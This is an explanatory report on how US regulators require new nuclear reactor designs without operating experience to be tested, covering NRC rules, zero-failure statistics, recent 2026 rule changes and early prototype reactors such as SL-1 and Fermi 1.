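# Testing requirements for novel nuclear reactor designs that lack operating experience

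## Why is a reactor that nobody has run hard to license?

In the United States, a company that wants to sell power from a nuclear reactor needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which reviews the company's evidence that the plant is safe. For a familiar design, much of that evidence comes from similar reactors that have run for decades. A new type has no such record, and the accidents that matter most are so rare that a few years of running would not reveal how often they happen. The applicant therefore has to find other evidence.

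Mark Holt of the Congressional Research Service, in *Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023), counted 92 operating US reactors. All are light-water reactors, a type cooled by ordinary water that industry commercialized in the 1950s and early 1960s. Developers of newer designs want to cool the core with helium, liquid sodium, lead or molten salt. Most of these ideas are old, but few reached a commercial-scale demonstration, and the US demonstrations took place decades ago.

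NRC staff wrote in *A Regulatory Review Roadmap For Non-Light Water Reactors* (2017) that the agency had based its reactor requirements primarily on experience with light-water reactors, and that other types have less operating experience and unfamiliar features that could complicate a review. A newer NRC rule, Part 53, is open to any reactor type (Nuclear Engineering International, 2026), but it does not supply the missing data.

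### Fission, decay heat and the three safety functions

When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can split (fission) into two lighter ones, releasing energy and two or three neutrons. If on average exactly one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the reaction sustains itself at a steady power. Power rises if the average is higher, and the reaction dies away if it is lower. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down. In a light-water reactor, the cooling water is also the moderator. Operators adjust the reaction with rods that absorb neutrons.

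Fully inserting the control rods stops fission, but the fuel keeps producing heat because the fragments of the split nuclei are radioactive and continue to decay. Touran (2011) puts this decay heat at about 6–7% of full power immediately after shutdown and below 1% within a day. For a large plant that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is roughly 200 megawatts at first and under 30 a day later. Coal and gas plants have no equivalent, because their heat production stops when combustion does (Engineering Library, *Decay Heat*). If nothing carries decay heat away, the core gets hotter until the fuel melts.

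The International Atomic Energy Agency, in a standard that the NRC staff quote, reduces reactor safety to three functions: controlling the chain reaction, removing heat from the reactor and the stored used fuel, and confining the radioactive material. Every design must perform these functions, but the ways of performing them do not carry over from one design to another. A light-water reactor that loses its water also loses its moderator, so the chain reaction fades by itself, although decay heat remains. A sodium-cooled reactor has no moderator to lose, so its designer must show that some other effect shuts the reaction down. Light-water fuel consists of solid pellets inside sealed metal tubes, which form the first barrier against a release. A molten salt reactor with liquid fuel has no such tubes and needs another barrier in their place.

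### What an operating fleet supplies

Analysts can calculate failure rates for conventional reactor parts by counting scheduled starts and failures over decades, across thousands of similar pumps, valves and diesel generators in a fleet of similar plants. They can't do this for a valve that has never spent ten years in hot salt. Early counts can also be misleading, because general experience shows that failures are frequent when a facility is new. NRC staff therefore advise applicants to assume higher failure rates for the first plant of a kind.

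Operating a fleet also reveals problems that nobody thought to look for. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening to the water in the reactor. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the grid connection and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup power. The NRC's *Backgrounder on New Nuclear Plant Designs* lists the issues that arose after Three Mile Island and the lessons of Fukushima among the matters that an application for design certification must cover. Some of these lessons apply to a sodium or salt reactor. Losing all electrical power is a danger to most designs, but a stuck valve on a vessel of pressurized water may have no equivalent in the new plant, which will have problems of its own that no one has seen yet.

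The operating fleet also supplies measurements for checking safety analysis codes, the computer programs engineers use to predict accidents. These codes contain formulas for friction, boiling, heat transfer and the chain reaction, and many of the formulas have coefficients fitted to measurements. Each startup, power change and unplanned shutdown yields temperatures and flows that analysts can compare with the code's predictions, a process called validation. Even for light-water reactors, however, these records seldom cover severe accident conditions, so measurements of those conditions have had to come mostly from experiments.

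### Five kinds of evidence, in one heating system

Many new reactors rely on natural circulation to remove decay heat, the same effect that drives central heating without a pump in some old houses. In those houses, a boiler in the cellar warms the water, which becomes less dense and rises through a pipe to the radiators. There it cools, becomes denser and sinks back to the boiler. In a reactor, the core takes the place of the boiler, and a heat exchanger higher up takes the place of the radiators. Engineers call a feature like this passive because it needs no pump, outside power or operator.

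The pressure driving the flow is so low that a pocket of trapped air or a half-closed valve can stall it. This pressure equals gravity times the height of the loop times the difference in density between the cold and the hot water. With radiators five metres above the boiler, and water rising at 80°C and returning at 60°C, it is 9.8 × 5 × 11.4, or about 560 pascals, which is the pressure under less than six centimetres of water.

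Suppose a builder wants to sell a thousand houses with this system and has to show that the boiler will never overheat. The builder could start with a separate-effects test, an experiment on one component or one physical process. For example, the builder could put a single radiator on a bench, feed it water at a known temperature and flow, and measure the heat it gives off. These tests show how far off each formula in the code may be, but not whether water will move at all once the parts are connected.

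To see how the parts interact, the builder needs an integral test, which runs a scaled model of the whole system. In a half-height model of a house's heating loop, with an electric heater at the bottom, the nearest radiator might take most of the flow while the top one stays cold. Bench tests of single radiators would not reveal this. But a narrow pipe has proportionally more friction than a wide one, so the flow in the model is not just a smaller version of the flow in the house.

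A safety analysis code links tests on the model to predictions for the house. The builder's code calculates the flow in a loop of any size, and the builder checks it against both sorts of test. If it matched loops between two and four metres high with water up to 80°C, the builder has reason to trust it in that range, but its prediction for a twelve-metre loop at 95°C is an extrapolation.

A developer might also build a prototype plant and fit it with extra instruments. NRC rules define a prototype plant as a reactor used to test new safety features. It is similar to the standard design in all features and size, but may have additional safety features during the testing period. A prototype removes the doubt about whether results from smaller tests apply at full size, but a developer will hesitate to deliberately cause the most severe faults in a plant with people living nearby.

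Operating experience accumulates over decades of widespread use. In that time, sludge builds up in the pipes, or somebody closes a valve and forgets it. A new design cannot have this evidence when the regulator must decide whether to license it.

NRC staff tell applicants to work through the possible tests from simplest to most complex, combining them where they can and asking at each stage whether a scaled test would do. The staff also warn that a prototype will generally not be enough by itself, so applicants should combine its data with data from component and system tests done elsewhere.

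### Why a clean record proves little about rare accidents

An applicant might still hope to show that a design is safe by running the first plant carefully and without accidents. How long that would take depends on how rare accidents have to be. In *SECY-89-102* (1990), the NRC's secretary, Samuel Chilk, recorded the Commission's view that a core damage probability below 1 in 10,000 per year of reactor operation was a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". The Commission refused to make such numbers a licensing requirement because the calculations behind them were too uncertain, but this one is still a reasonable yardstick.

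Statisticians have a short answer to what a spotless record can show. Let p be the chance of an accident in one trial, and assume that p is the same in every trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through one trial without an accident is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Now ask how large p could be before a clean record became implausible, taking a 5% chance as the limit:

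(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch and colleagues, 1995) explained the rule to surgeons, crediting a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. It examined published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major vascular injury, and found that the records were compatible with rates as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another. The paper described the bound as the worst case that fits the data. The true rate may be far lower, and a small series does not make an operation more dangerous. *Confidence intervals for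 maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) observes that reliability engineers and safety certifiers face the same difficulty, since zero failures are common in their records too.

If a design runs for n reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year) without an accident, there is 95% confidence that its rate of core damage is below about 3/n per reactor-year. Showing that the rate is below the benchmark of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes 30,000 accident-free reactor-years, or about 326 years for 92 identical reactors. One accident during that time would raise the requirement to about 47,000 reactor-years. Showing that a design meets the goal industry had set itself by 1990, 1 in 100,000, would take 300,000 accident-free reactor-years.

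Ten years without an accident at a single new plant would establish almost nothing about its accident rate. The approximation is poor with so few trials, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26% a year, so the record could not rule out an average of one accident every four years. Nobody would seriously believe a rate that high, because engineers know something about the plant besides its record.

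*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events in about 10,000–15,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, depending on whether the three damaged reactors at Fukushima count as one event or three. At the light-water benchmark of one event per 10,000 reactor-years, the expected number would be about one. Even if that were the true rate, chance alone would produce three or more events in 8–19% of such histories, and five or more in under 2%. Counting five treats three meltdowns with one cause as independent accidents, and either count includes Chernobyl, which was not a light-water reactor. The combined record of several hundred reactors therefore leaves it unclear whether the fleet met the benchmark, and a design with no operating record cannot show that it meets the benchmark by counting accidents.

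Engineers have to rely on what they know besides the operating record. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues more generally that when a count is zero, other available information is especially valuable, and an analyst should use all of it. In Bayesian statistics, that information enters through the prior, which expresses what one has reason to believe before counting. For a reactor, it concerns how an accident could happen.

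In a hypothetical design, core damage requires three failures in one episode. The plant loses its grid connection, which happens once in ten years. The backup generators then fail to start, which happens one time in a hundred, and the natural-circulation loop also fails to start, which happens one time in ten. Multiplying these gives a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year. By the rule of three, about 300 starts without a failure are enough to put the generators' failure rate below one in a hundred, and about 30 runs without a failure put the loop's below one in ten. These tests would take months or a few years.

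Experimenters can also do things to a rig that no operator would do to a working plant, such as injecting gas into the loop, choking a valve or turning down the cooling until the flow stalls. These tests show how much margin separates normal conditions from failure. Similarly, NRC staff note that a test reactor can hold fuel for long periods at temperatures above those expected in a prototype. A plant that runs well never reaches such conditions, so even many years of operating experience do not show what would happen under them.

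This kind of evidence also has weaknesses. The multiplication above is valid only if the failures are independent, and at Fukushima one earthquake and its tsunami disabled both the grid supply and most of the backup. Tests also can't cover a mechanism that nobody has thought of, which is why regulators keep collecting operating experience after they license a plant. Without tests, though, an applicant with a new reactor would have only unchecked calculations as evidence about rare accidents.

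The NRC expects the applicant to produce the safety evidence because the applicant chose the design, knows it best and stands to profit from it. If the NRC devised and ran the tests itself, it would be judging its own work.

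## What must the applicant show under US law?

For most new types of reactor, the rule is paragraph (e) of section 50.43 in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the compilation of US agency rules. The paragraph is about 200 words long. Section 50.43 applies to class 103 licences, which a company needs to generate commercial power. Research and test reactors have a different class of licence, so the section does not cover them.

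### Designs and applications that the rule covers

Paragraph (e) applies to any design that differs significantly from the light-water designs that the NRC licensed before 1997. It also applies to any design that performs its safety functions by "simplified, inherent, passive, or other innovative means". A reactor cooled by helium or sodium is covered because of its coolant alone. A light-water reactor is covered if, for example, its emergency cooling works by gravity instead of pumps. The regulation does not define "significantly", but few developers would gain much by arguing over the word, since almost every new design relies on some passive feature.

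Five kinds of application must meet this requirement: those for an operating licence, a combined licence (permission to build and run a plant in one document), certification of a design independent of any site, standard approval of such a design, and a licence to manufacture reactors in a factory. A construction permit is exempt, so a developer who takes the older two-step route, with a permit to build and later a licence to operate, can start building while some tests are still running. The developer then bears the commercial risk that a late test goes badly. The NRC can grant the permit if the applicant identifies the features that still need research and has a programme that should settle the open questions by the time construction ends. An NRC notice of November 2026 gave immediate effect to such a permit for Long Mott, a gas-cooled plant planned in Texas.

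### What each clause requires

A hypothetical sodium-cooled reactor has two passive features. If the core overheats, its metal expands, more neutrons leak out and the chain reaction dies away. A natural-circulation loop then carries the decay heat to the outside air.

Under clause (1)(i), the applicant must demonstrate the performance of each individual safety feature through "either analysis, appropriate test programs, experience, or a combination thereof". For the loop, this means showing how much heat it removes, at what sodium temperatures, and how soon after shutdown the flow starts.

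Under clause (1)(ii), the applicant must show that interdependent effects among the features are acceptable. In this reactor, for example, overheating shuts the chain reaction down, but if a loop then cools the core too well, the metal shrinks again, fewer neutrons leak out, and the reaction can restart. The reactor might then settle at a low power instead of staying off, even though each feature works as designed. That may be safe, but an applicant who had tested the features only separately would have no measurements of it.

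Clause (1)(iii) requires sufficient data on the safety features to assess the safety analysis codes over a sufficient range of normal operation, transients (disturbances such as a pump stopping) and specified accident sequences, including "equilibrium core conditions". A reactor starts with only fresh fuel. Operators replace part of it at each refuelling, and after several rounds the mixture of new and used fuel settles into a repeating pattern called the equilibrium core.

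The condition matters because used fuel behaves differently from fresh fuel. It contains plutonium, and about 0.2% of the neutrons from fission of plutonium-239 are delayed, compared with 0.65% for uranium-235. Delayed neutrons make the chain reaction change slowly enough to control. Used fuel also holds more long-lived fission products, so it gives off more heat in the weeks after a shutdown. Measurements on a new core would therefore miss conditions in which the reactor operates for most of its life. The clause is harder to apply to very small reactors (microreactors) that are meant to run for years on a single load of fuel. Their developers would presumably have to cover the fuel's changing condition throughout that time.

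Under clause (2), the applicant can instead show acceptable testing of a prototype plant over the same range, again including equilibrium core conditions. The NRC may then impose extra requirements on the prototype's site, safety features or operation to protect the public and the staff during the tests. For example, it could require a remote location, a stronger containment building or a power limit.

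### How much the wording leaves to judgement

Read literally, "or a combination thereof" permits an applicant to establish both the performance of a feature and its interactions by analysis alone. Nobody would object to this for some features, such as a tank draining through a pipe, where the drain time is a textbook calculation. But the pressure driving natural circulation in liquid sodium is slight, so few engineers would trust a calculation of it that nobody had compared with an experiment.

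The clause on codes closes most of this gap, since an applicant can't rely on a code that no measurements support. But the data only have to exist, so an applicant may use a national laboratory's old experiments or another developer's published results, and could in principle comply without running any tests of its own.

Paragraph (e) uses the word "sufficient" three times and "acceptable" twice, with no number attached to either. By contrast, section 50.46, which covers light-water reactors that lose their coolant, limits the calculated temperature of the metal around the fuel to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Paragraph (e) has no comparable figure for how many tests an applicant needs, at what scale, how large an error in a code is tolerable, or how far a calculation may go beyond the tested range. Some of this is unavoidable, because a single limit would not suit reactors cooled by helium, sodium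 and molten salt, which use different fuels. In practice, the standard is whatever the NRC's reviewers accept for each design.

The staff's 2017 guidance on testing needs and prototype plants isn't binding, but an applicant who ignores it must persuade the same staff another way. The guidance advises against relying on a prototype alone, which is stricter than the regulation, because the text of paragraph (e) lets an applicant test a prototype instead of making any of the showings on features, interactions and data.

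Courts seldom overrule judgements of this sort. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), a case about the NRC's assumptions on nuclear waste, the Supreme Court held that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's design standard, SSR-2/1 (2016), which does not bind the NRC, allows fewer kinds of evidence. For an unproven feature, the designer must rely on research programmes, performance tests with specific acceptance criteria, or operating experience from other relevant uses, and cannot rely on analysis alone. The designer must also test the feature as far as practicable before it enters service, and the operator must monitor it afterwards.

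British practice is closer to the American rule. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety Assessment Principles* (2014), which guide its inspectors, allow experience, tests, analysis or a combination where no established engineering code fits, if the evidence is proportionate to the component's importance for safety. British law also requires operators to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, so an inspector can ask why an applicant skipped a cheap and informative test even if the calculation looks good.

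### From the 1989 rule to Part 53

The NRC first adopted this test in 1989, in Part 52, the rule that introduced certification of standard designs. It applied to anyone seeking certification of a design with unfamiliar safety features, who could either make the separate showings or use a full-size prototype on an appropriate site. The NRC reviewed Westinghouse's AP600, a light-water reactor with passive cooling, under this version in the 1990s.

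The NRC proposed corrections to Part 52 in 2003, proposed a broader rewrite in 2006, and published the final revision in August 2007. The revision moved the testing requirement to section 50.43 and listed the five approvals it applies to. A company applying for an ordinary operating licence must now meet the same requirement as one seeking a design certificate. The NRC also removed the wording on size and siting from the prototype clause and gave itself the power to impose conditions instead, although its definition of a prototype plant still requires similarity in size.

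Part 53, the newer licensing route for reactors of any type, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), the industry's trade association. Its equivalent of section 50.43(e) is section 53.440(a)(1), which the NRC describes as containing the same foundational requirement. An applicant must show that the plant's safety features meet functional design criteria, which state what each feature has to achieve, such as removing a given amount of heat. The applicant may use analyses, test programmes, prototype testing, operating experience or some combination of them, and must consider interdependent effects and the conditions the features will face over the plant's life. Section 53.440(a)(1) lists prototype testing alongside the other kinds of evidence, which is closer to the staff's advice than the either-or wording of section 50.43(e).

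### Credit for reactors that other agencies approved

The Department of Energy and the Department of War (the Department of Defense until 2025) can permit reactors under their own authority, without an NRC licence. A developer may therefore apply to the NRC with a design that has already passed a federal safety review, and perhaps with a reactor that has already run. The NRC must then decide how much credit to give for the earlier review and any operating experience.

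Section 5(d) of Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, directs the NRC to create an expedited pathway for designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense has tested and that have demonstrated the ability to function safely. The NRC's review is to focus solely on risks from the new uses that its licence would permit, "rather than revisiting risks that have already been addressed", as the NRC paraphrases the order.

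In April 2026 the NRC proposed to add a third option to section 50.43(e). Instead of making the separate showings or using a prototype, an applicant could have relied on a prior authorization together with successful testing. It would still have had to identify how the authorization satisfied NRC regulations. But because the existing options are alternatives, an applicant that chose the new one could have argued that it no longer had to show, for instance, that it had enough data to check its codes.

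The NRC's final rule, released on 22 October 2026, closes off that argument. It puts the provision in a new paragraph (f), which makes information from a prior authorization a means of showing what paragraph (e) already requires. Applicants must identify how parts of the authorization satisfy NRC regulations, now expressly including paragraph (e). They must also address any change in the design, its function, its hazards, its site or the safety assumptions behind the earlier review. The NRC amended section 53.440(a)(1) in a similar way for applicants under Part 53.

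Section 50.43(f) saves a developer work only to the extent that its new reactor resembles the one it has already run. For example, a developer might have run a one-megawatt reactor for six months on a federal site in the desert and now want to sell a five-megawatt version to a riverside hospital. The earlier data on how the fuel and shutdown system behaved might still apply, but the developer would need new evidence for the higher power, years of ageing, flooding and an evacuation that includes patients.

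ExecutiveGov reported in *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* that the rule would take effect 30 days after publication in the Federal Register, which the NRC expected within a week. On 23 November the NRC still said it was publishing the rule separately.

The NRC's staff guidance on the new pathway, DANU-ISG-2026-02, took effect the same day. The guidance is voluntary, and the NRC received 56 comments on the draft, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). It is a roadmap to NRC requirements in selected areas of reactor safety and does not list everything an applicant must meet. It aims to help developers plan early, so that the evidence they give to the Department of Energy or the Department of War overlaps as far as possible with what the NRC will want later, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance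 on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026). The NRC expected applicants to use the approach for entire reactor designs or major portions of them, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *The NRC Seeks Public Comment by May 18 on Interim Guidance* (2026).

### The objections and the NRC's reply

The NRC received 136 separate comments on the proposed rule. Supporters included the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the reactor developers Valar Atomics and Deep Fission. They complained that the usual licensing routes were slow and expensive, FedScoop reported in *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Sceptics included the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, the Oregon Department of Energy, and the New York State Energy Research and Development Authority.

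Beyond Nuclear and NIRS (2026), two groups that oppose nuclear power, joined others in arguing that the proposed way of speeding up decisions conflicted with the Atomic Energy Act, the Energy Reorganization Act and the constitutional requirement of due process, among other laws. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 is the most relevant of these because it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and created the NRC as a separate regulator. The promotional work eventually passed to the Department of Energy. The critics worry that crediting the department's approvals partly undoes that separation.

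Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists had already called an October 2025 agreement between the two agencies "yet another dangerous slide away from independent safety regulation". E&E News reported in *Nuclear regulator signs on to streamlined reactor licensing* that under this agreement, NRC reviews of reactors approved by the Department of Energy would focus only on new risks, such as those from later design changes.

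Other commenters pointed out that the departments may accept different levels of risk and have different rules for containment, and that some of their data may be classified, which would keep outsiders from checking them. The strength of these points depends on how demanding the original review was. *DOE-STD-1271-2025* (2025), the Department of Energy's standard for authorizing reactors, lets applicants negotiate with the department and use "the minimum requirements necessary" for safe and secure design, construction and operation. The process is also meant to feed efficiently into an NRC licence. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*, accused the department of cutting hundreds of pages of detailed safety requirements and leaving companies wide discretion. Minimal requirements aren't necessarily inadequate, and a demonstration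 on an isolated site may need fewer of them. But a reviewer who gives credit for the earlier review has to know which questions it left out.

The NRC replied that the rule did not change any underlying requirement and that "nothing in this rule allows the NRC to forego an independent review". It said it had added the new subsection to make clear that safety standards stayed the same. The legal standard does appear to be intact. It is less clear how deeply NRC staff will examine evidence that another agency has accepted. In April the NRC expected to save money by not repeating overlapping technical reviews by the other departments, though it could not estimate how much. The less it repeats, the more its independence depends on checking whether the earlier work applies to the commercial plant, rather than whether that work was correct. Such a check could miss an error shared by the earlier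 reactor and the commercial plant, such as a wrong assumption about how the fuel fails.

The rule does not prevent staff from looking further when something seems doubtful, so the quality of a review depends largely on how many experienced staff the NRC has. NRC Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time positions in fiscal 2027. However, NRC staff now observe the other departments' reviews while they are under way, which should help them understand the basis for an authorization. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that favours advanced reactors, supported the rule's objective but asked the NRC to preserve its independence visibly, because a reform that the public distrusts may not outlast a change of government.

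### The advisory committee and the rules still in draft

Besides the staff, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, examines reactor applications and advises the Commission. Congress gave it this role in a 1957 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act. On 17 November 2026 the NRC published a rule that limits the committee to reviews the NRC considers legally necessary and to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues, as The Vanguard USA reported in *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December. It ends the committee's reviews of NRC safety research every three years and the requirement to refer licence renewals to the committee. It also sets a minimum of seven members, compared with the nine the committee has recently had.

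Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that first-of-a-kind designs remain within the committee's scope and that its chairman, Greg Halnon, endorsed the change. A new type of reactor may therefore lose little outside scrutiny at first. It is less clear whether a design that has already run under a Department of Energy authorization will still count as novel when its developer applies for a commercial licence. If the NRC decides it does not, the reactor could receive a lighter staff review and less outside scrutiny.

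On 1 May 2026, the NRC proposed a separate licensing route, Part 57, for microreactors and other reactors of comparable risk, with a similar provision for crediting prior authorizations. Its October notice on section 50.43(f) still referred to Part 57 as a proposal. In a comment published by the California Attorney General's Office, state attorneys general objected that the draft "abdicates to industry the NRC's core regulatory function" because it lacks explicit technical parameters for each type of fuel and design. One could make the same complaint about the word "sufficient" in section 50.43(e), but theirs applies to a whole licensing framework.

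Parts 50 and 52 may also change. On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of its reactor rules. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told POWER that he was aiming for the Commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (*NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

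## Why not build one and see what happens?

A developer who relies on a reactor that has already run assumes that engineers can learn something from it about the next one. The records of four reactors that started up in the United States between 1958 and 1974, each new in some important way, show how far that assumption holds. An accident at SL-1 in Idaho killed three men, some of the fuel melted at Fermi 1 in Michigan, and Fort St. Vrain in Colorado was out of service for much of its life. Peach Bottom 1 in Pennsylvania largely succeeded.

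### SL-1: the warnings came from the reactor itself

The US Army wanted a small plant to heat and power remote Arctic bases, and Argonne National Laboratory built one, SL-1, at a government test station in the Idaho desert. *Some Aspects of the WTR and SL-1 Accidents* (Tardiff, 1962) uses the official investigation to describe what happened to it. SL-1 produced 3 megawatts of heat. It first sustained a chain reaction in August 1958 and completed a 500-hour test at full power that December. The contractor Combustion Engineering then ran it to train military crews and to see how the fuel and equipment aged.

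The core had room for 59 fuel assemblies and nine control rods. Low-power experiments showed that 40 assemblies and five rods would meet the Army's needs, so Argonne settled on the smaller core, which was easier to transport. This made the central rod unusually powerful. Pulling it out could start the chain reaction even with the other four rods fully inserted. Argonne's early measurements showed that this took 19.2 inches of withdrawal, but by September 1960 it took only 14.3 inches.

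To make the fuel last three years, Argonne had loaded more uranium than the reactor needed at first, and offset the excess with strips containing boron, which absorbs neutrons. Attempts to mix the boron into the fuel had failed, so welders attached the strips to the sides of the fuel assemblies. In August 1959 inspectors noticed that some strips were bowing. A year later the strips had wedged neighbouring assemblies together, and two had come off one assembly. The core was also gaining reactivity (the tendency of its chain reaction to grow) faster than calculated, possibly because it was losing boron. In November 1960 the operators added strips of cadmium, another neutron absorber, and kept running the reactor.

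The control rods were sticking too. The operating logs covered about 4,300 rod movements, 84 of them unsatisfactory. In 46 cases a rod did not fall freely during an emergency shutdown, and its motor had to drive it down. Rods stuck or moved sluggishly 33 times in November and December 1960 alone. The crews had grown used to minor trouble, and nobody told the Atomic Energy Commission that it was getting worse.

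On the evening of 3 January 1961, during a maintenance shutdown, three men were reconnecting the central rod to its drive. One of them had to lift the rod by hand. His instructions limited the lift to four inches, but no mechanical stop enforced the limit. General Electric, which dismantled the reactor afterwards, found the rod jammed at 20 inches of withdrawal. That was far enough for prompt criticality, in which the chain reaction sustains itself without the delayed neutrons and so grows too fast to control. According to *Accident Consequences*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, power reached nearly 20,000 megawatts for about four thousandths of a second. Steam drove a slug of water into the vessel's lid, and the vessel jumped, shearing its steam pipe. Two of the men died instantly and the third within hours.

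General Electric's investigators reported in 1962 that only withdrawal of the rod by hand fitted the evidence, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor*. They could not establish why the man had lifted it so far. Tardiff found no evidence linking the sticking rods or the damaged strips directly to the accident, so we cannot conclude that the rod stuck and then came free when he pulled hard.

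The 500-hour run was too short to reveal damage that took a year or more to develop. Irradiating a welded strip beforehand in an existing test reactor would probably have shown the bowing. A bench test might have caught the rod trouble, which began early in the plant's life. If 2% of rod movements fail, about 150 trials give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Argonne would have learned nothing new about the central rod from either test, though. Measurements had already shown that this rod alone could start the reactor, and the Army and its contractors accepted this. According to Idaho National Laboratory, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress after the accident that future designs would not allow it. Only two independent reviews had covered the safety of the whole plant, the later in February 1959, before the strips began to bow. Most formal inspections after that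 dealt with radiation protection and industrial safety, and the inspection teams included no nuclear engineers, so no qualified outsider was examining the faults that appeared in the prototype.

### Fermi 1: a safety feature that blocked the coolant

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a sodium-cooled fast breeder, a reactor that uses fast neutrons to make more fuel than it consumes. The site was on the shore of Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit and 30 from Toledo. Devanney's *Prototype Testing, Part 1* reports that the only American reactor of this kind had just partially melted down after its fuel elements bowed unexpectedly. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told the Atomic Energy Commission that year that too little was known to assure safe operation at the site.

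Devanney, who campaigns for prototypes, quotes a letter from Harvey Brooks, who chaired the subcommittee on the project. Brooks expected "serious surprises", many of them in apparently trivial details that could still affect safety. He argued that experiments and theory could settle the questions engineers already had, while a prototype would reveal the ones they had not thought of. The committee wanted a larger prototype built at a remote location first. The Atomic Energy Commission thought that models and tests of subsystems would be enough, and issued a provisional construction permit in August 1956 without public hearings, as the law then allowed.

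Three labour unions challenged the construction permit. An appeals court agreed with them in 1960 that the Atomic Energy Commission had to be as sure of the reactor's safety before construction as before operation. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that Congress had intended a step-by-step procedure. To grant a construction permit, the agency needed reasonable assurance that a reactor of this general type could operate safely at the site. It could leave the definitive safety finding until the company applied to run the plant.

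Justice Douglas, dissenting from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision, called this "a light-hearted approach" to an exceptionally dangerous process. He argued that once a company had spent millions on a plant, the momentum would be on its side. The majority answered that the company had built at its own risk, since the permit warned that it might never receive an operating licence. Today's two-step licensing process still works this way, and Douglas's concern applies to it as much as it did to Fermi 1.

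The fault that eventually stopped the reactor came from a part added to make it safer. A cone beneath the core directed the incoming sodium upwards. If the core melted, the cone was also supposed to spread out the molten fuel so that it could not collect into a mass able to sustain a chain reaction. Late in construction, engineers covered the cone with six thin zirconium plates to protect it from the heat of the molten fuel, as described in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*. Screws held the plates in place.

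The operators of Fermi 1 started it up cautiously. It first sustained a chain reaction in August 1963 and ran nuclear tests below 1 megawatt through 1965 (Costello, 1969, *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*). The operators then raised power in steps, reaching 100 megawatts of heat in July 1966. They noticed abnormal temperatures in parts of the core and moved some fuel assemblies to investigate. On 5 October 1966, while they were raising power again, radiation alarms sounded and they shut the reactor down. About 40% of one assembly and 25% of another had melted, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*. Later calculations and laboratory experiments indicated that a loose plate had cut the coolant flow to those assemblies by about 97%.

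Finding the cause took two years. Workers removed one loose plate in March 1968. That November, after draining the sodium, they found another, bent and flattened, in a part of the vessel they had not been able to see properly before. Costello thought this second plate was the more likely cause because of its broad flat surface. A third plate was still attached but had lost a screw.

A component test, with a plate screwed to a metal cone in a flow loop for a few months, would have been cheap and might well have shown the screws working loose. But someone would first have had to suspect the plates, which were there only for an accident that nobody expected. An integral test might also have missed the problem, because the designers of a scaled rig choose which parts to reproduce, and a thin lining with no role in normal operation is an obvious one to leave out. The best argument for Brooks's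 position is that a complete plant contains every part, whether or not anyone considers it important, but that does not explain why the plant had to be near Detroit.

The owner removed the remaining plates, fitted guards to the assembly inlets and installed new instruments to detect trouble in the fuel. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) found that the reactor could restart at up to 200 megawatts without undue risk to the public. According to a 1974 opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Morningside Renewal Council, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*, the reactor never returned to regular operation and was by then being decommissioned.

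### Peach Bottom 1 and Fort St. Vrain: a good prototype, then a bigger plant

Peach Bottom 1 produced about 40 megawatts of electricity from a helium-cooled graphite core between 1967 and 1974. In its first load of fuel, the coatings on the fuel particles broke down and many of the graphite sleeves around the fuel cracked. A second load with better coatings did not have this problem. Outside planned research shutdowns, the plant was available about 88% of the time. Supporters of prototypes hope for this kind of outcome, in which engineers find a fault in a small reactor, correct it and confirm the correction in the same plant.

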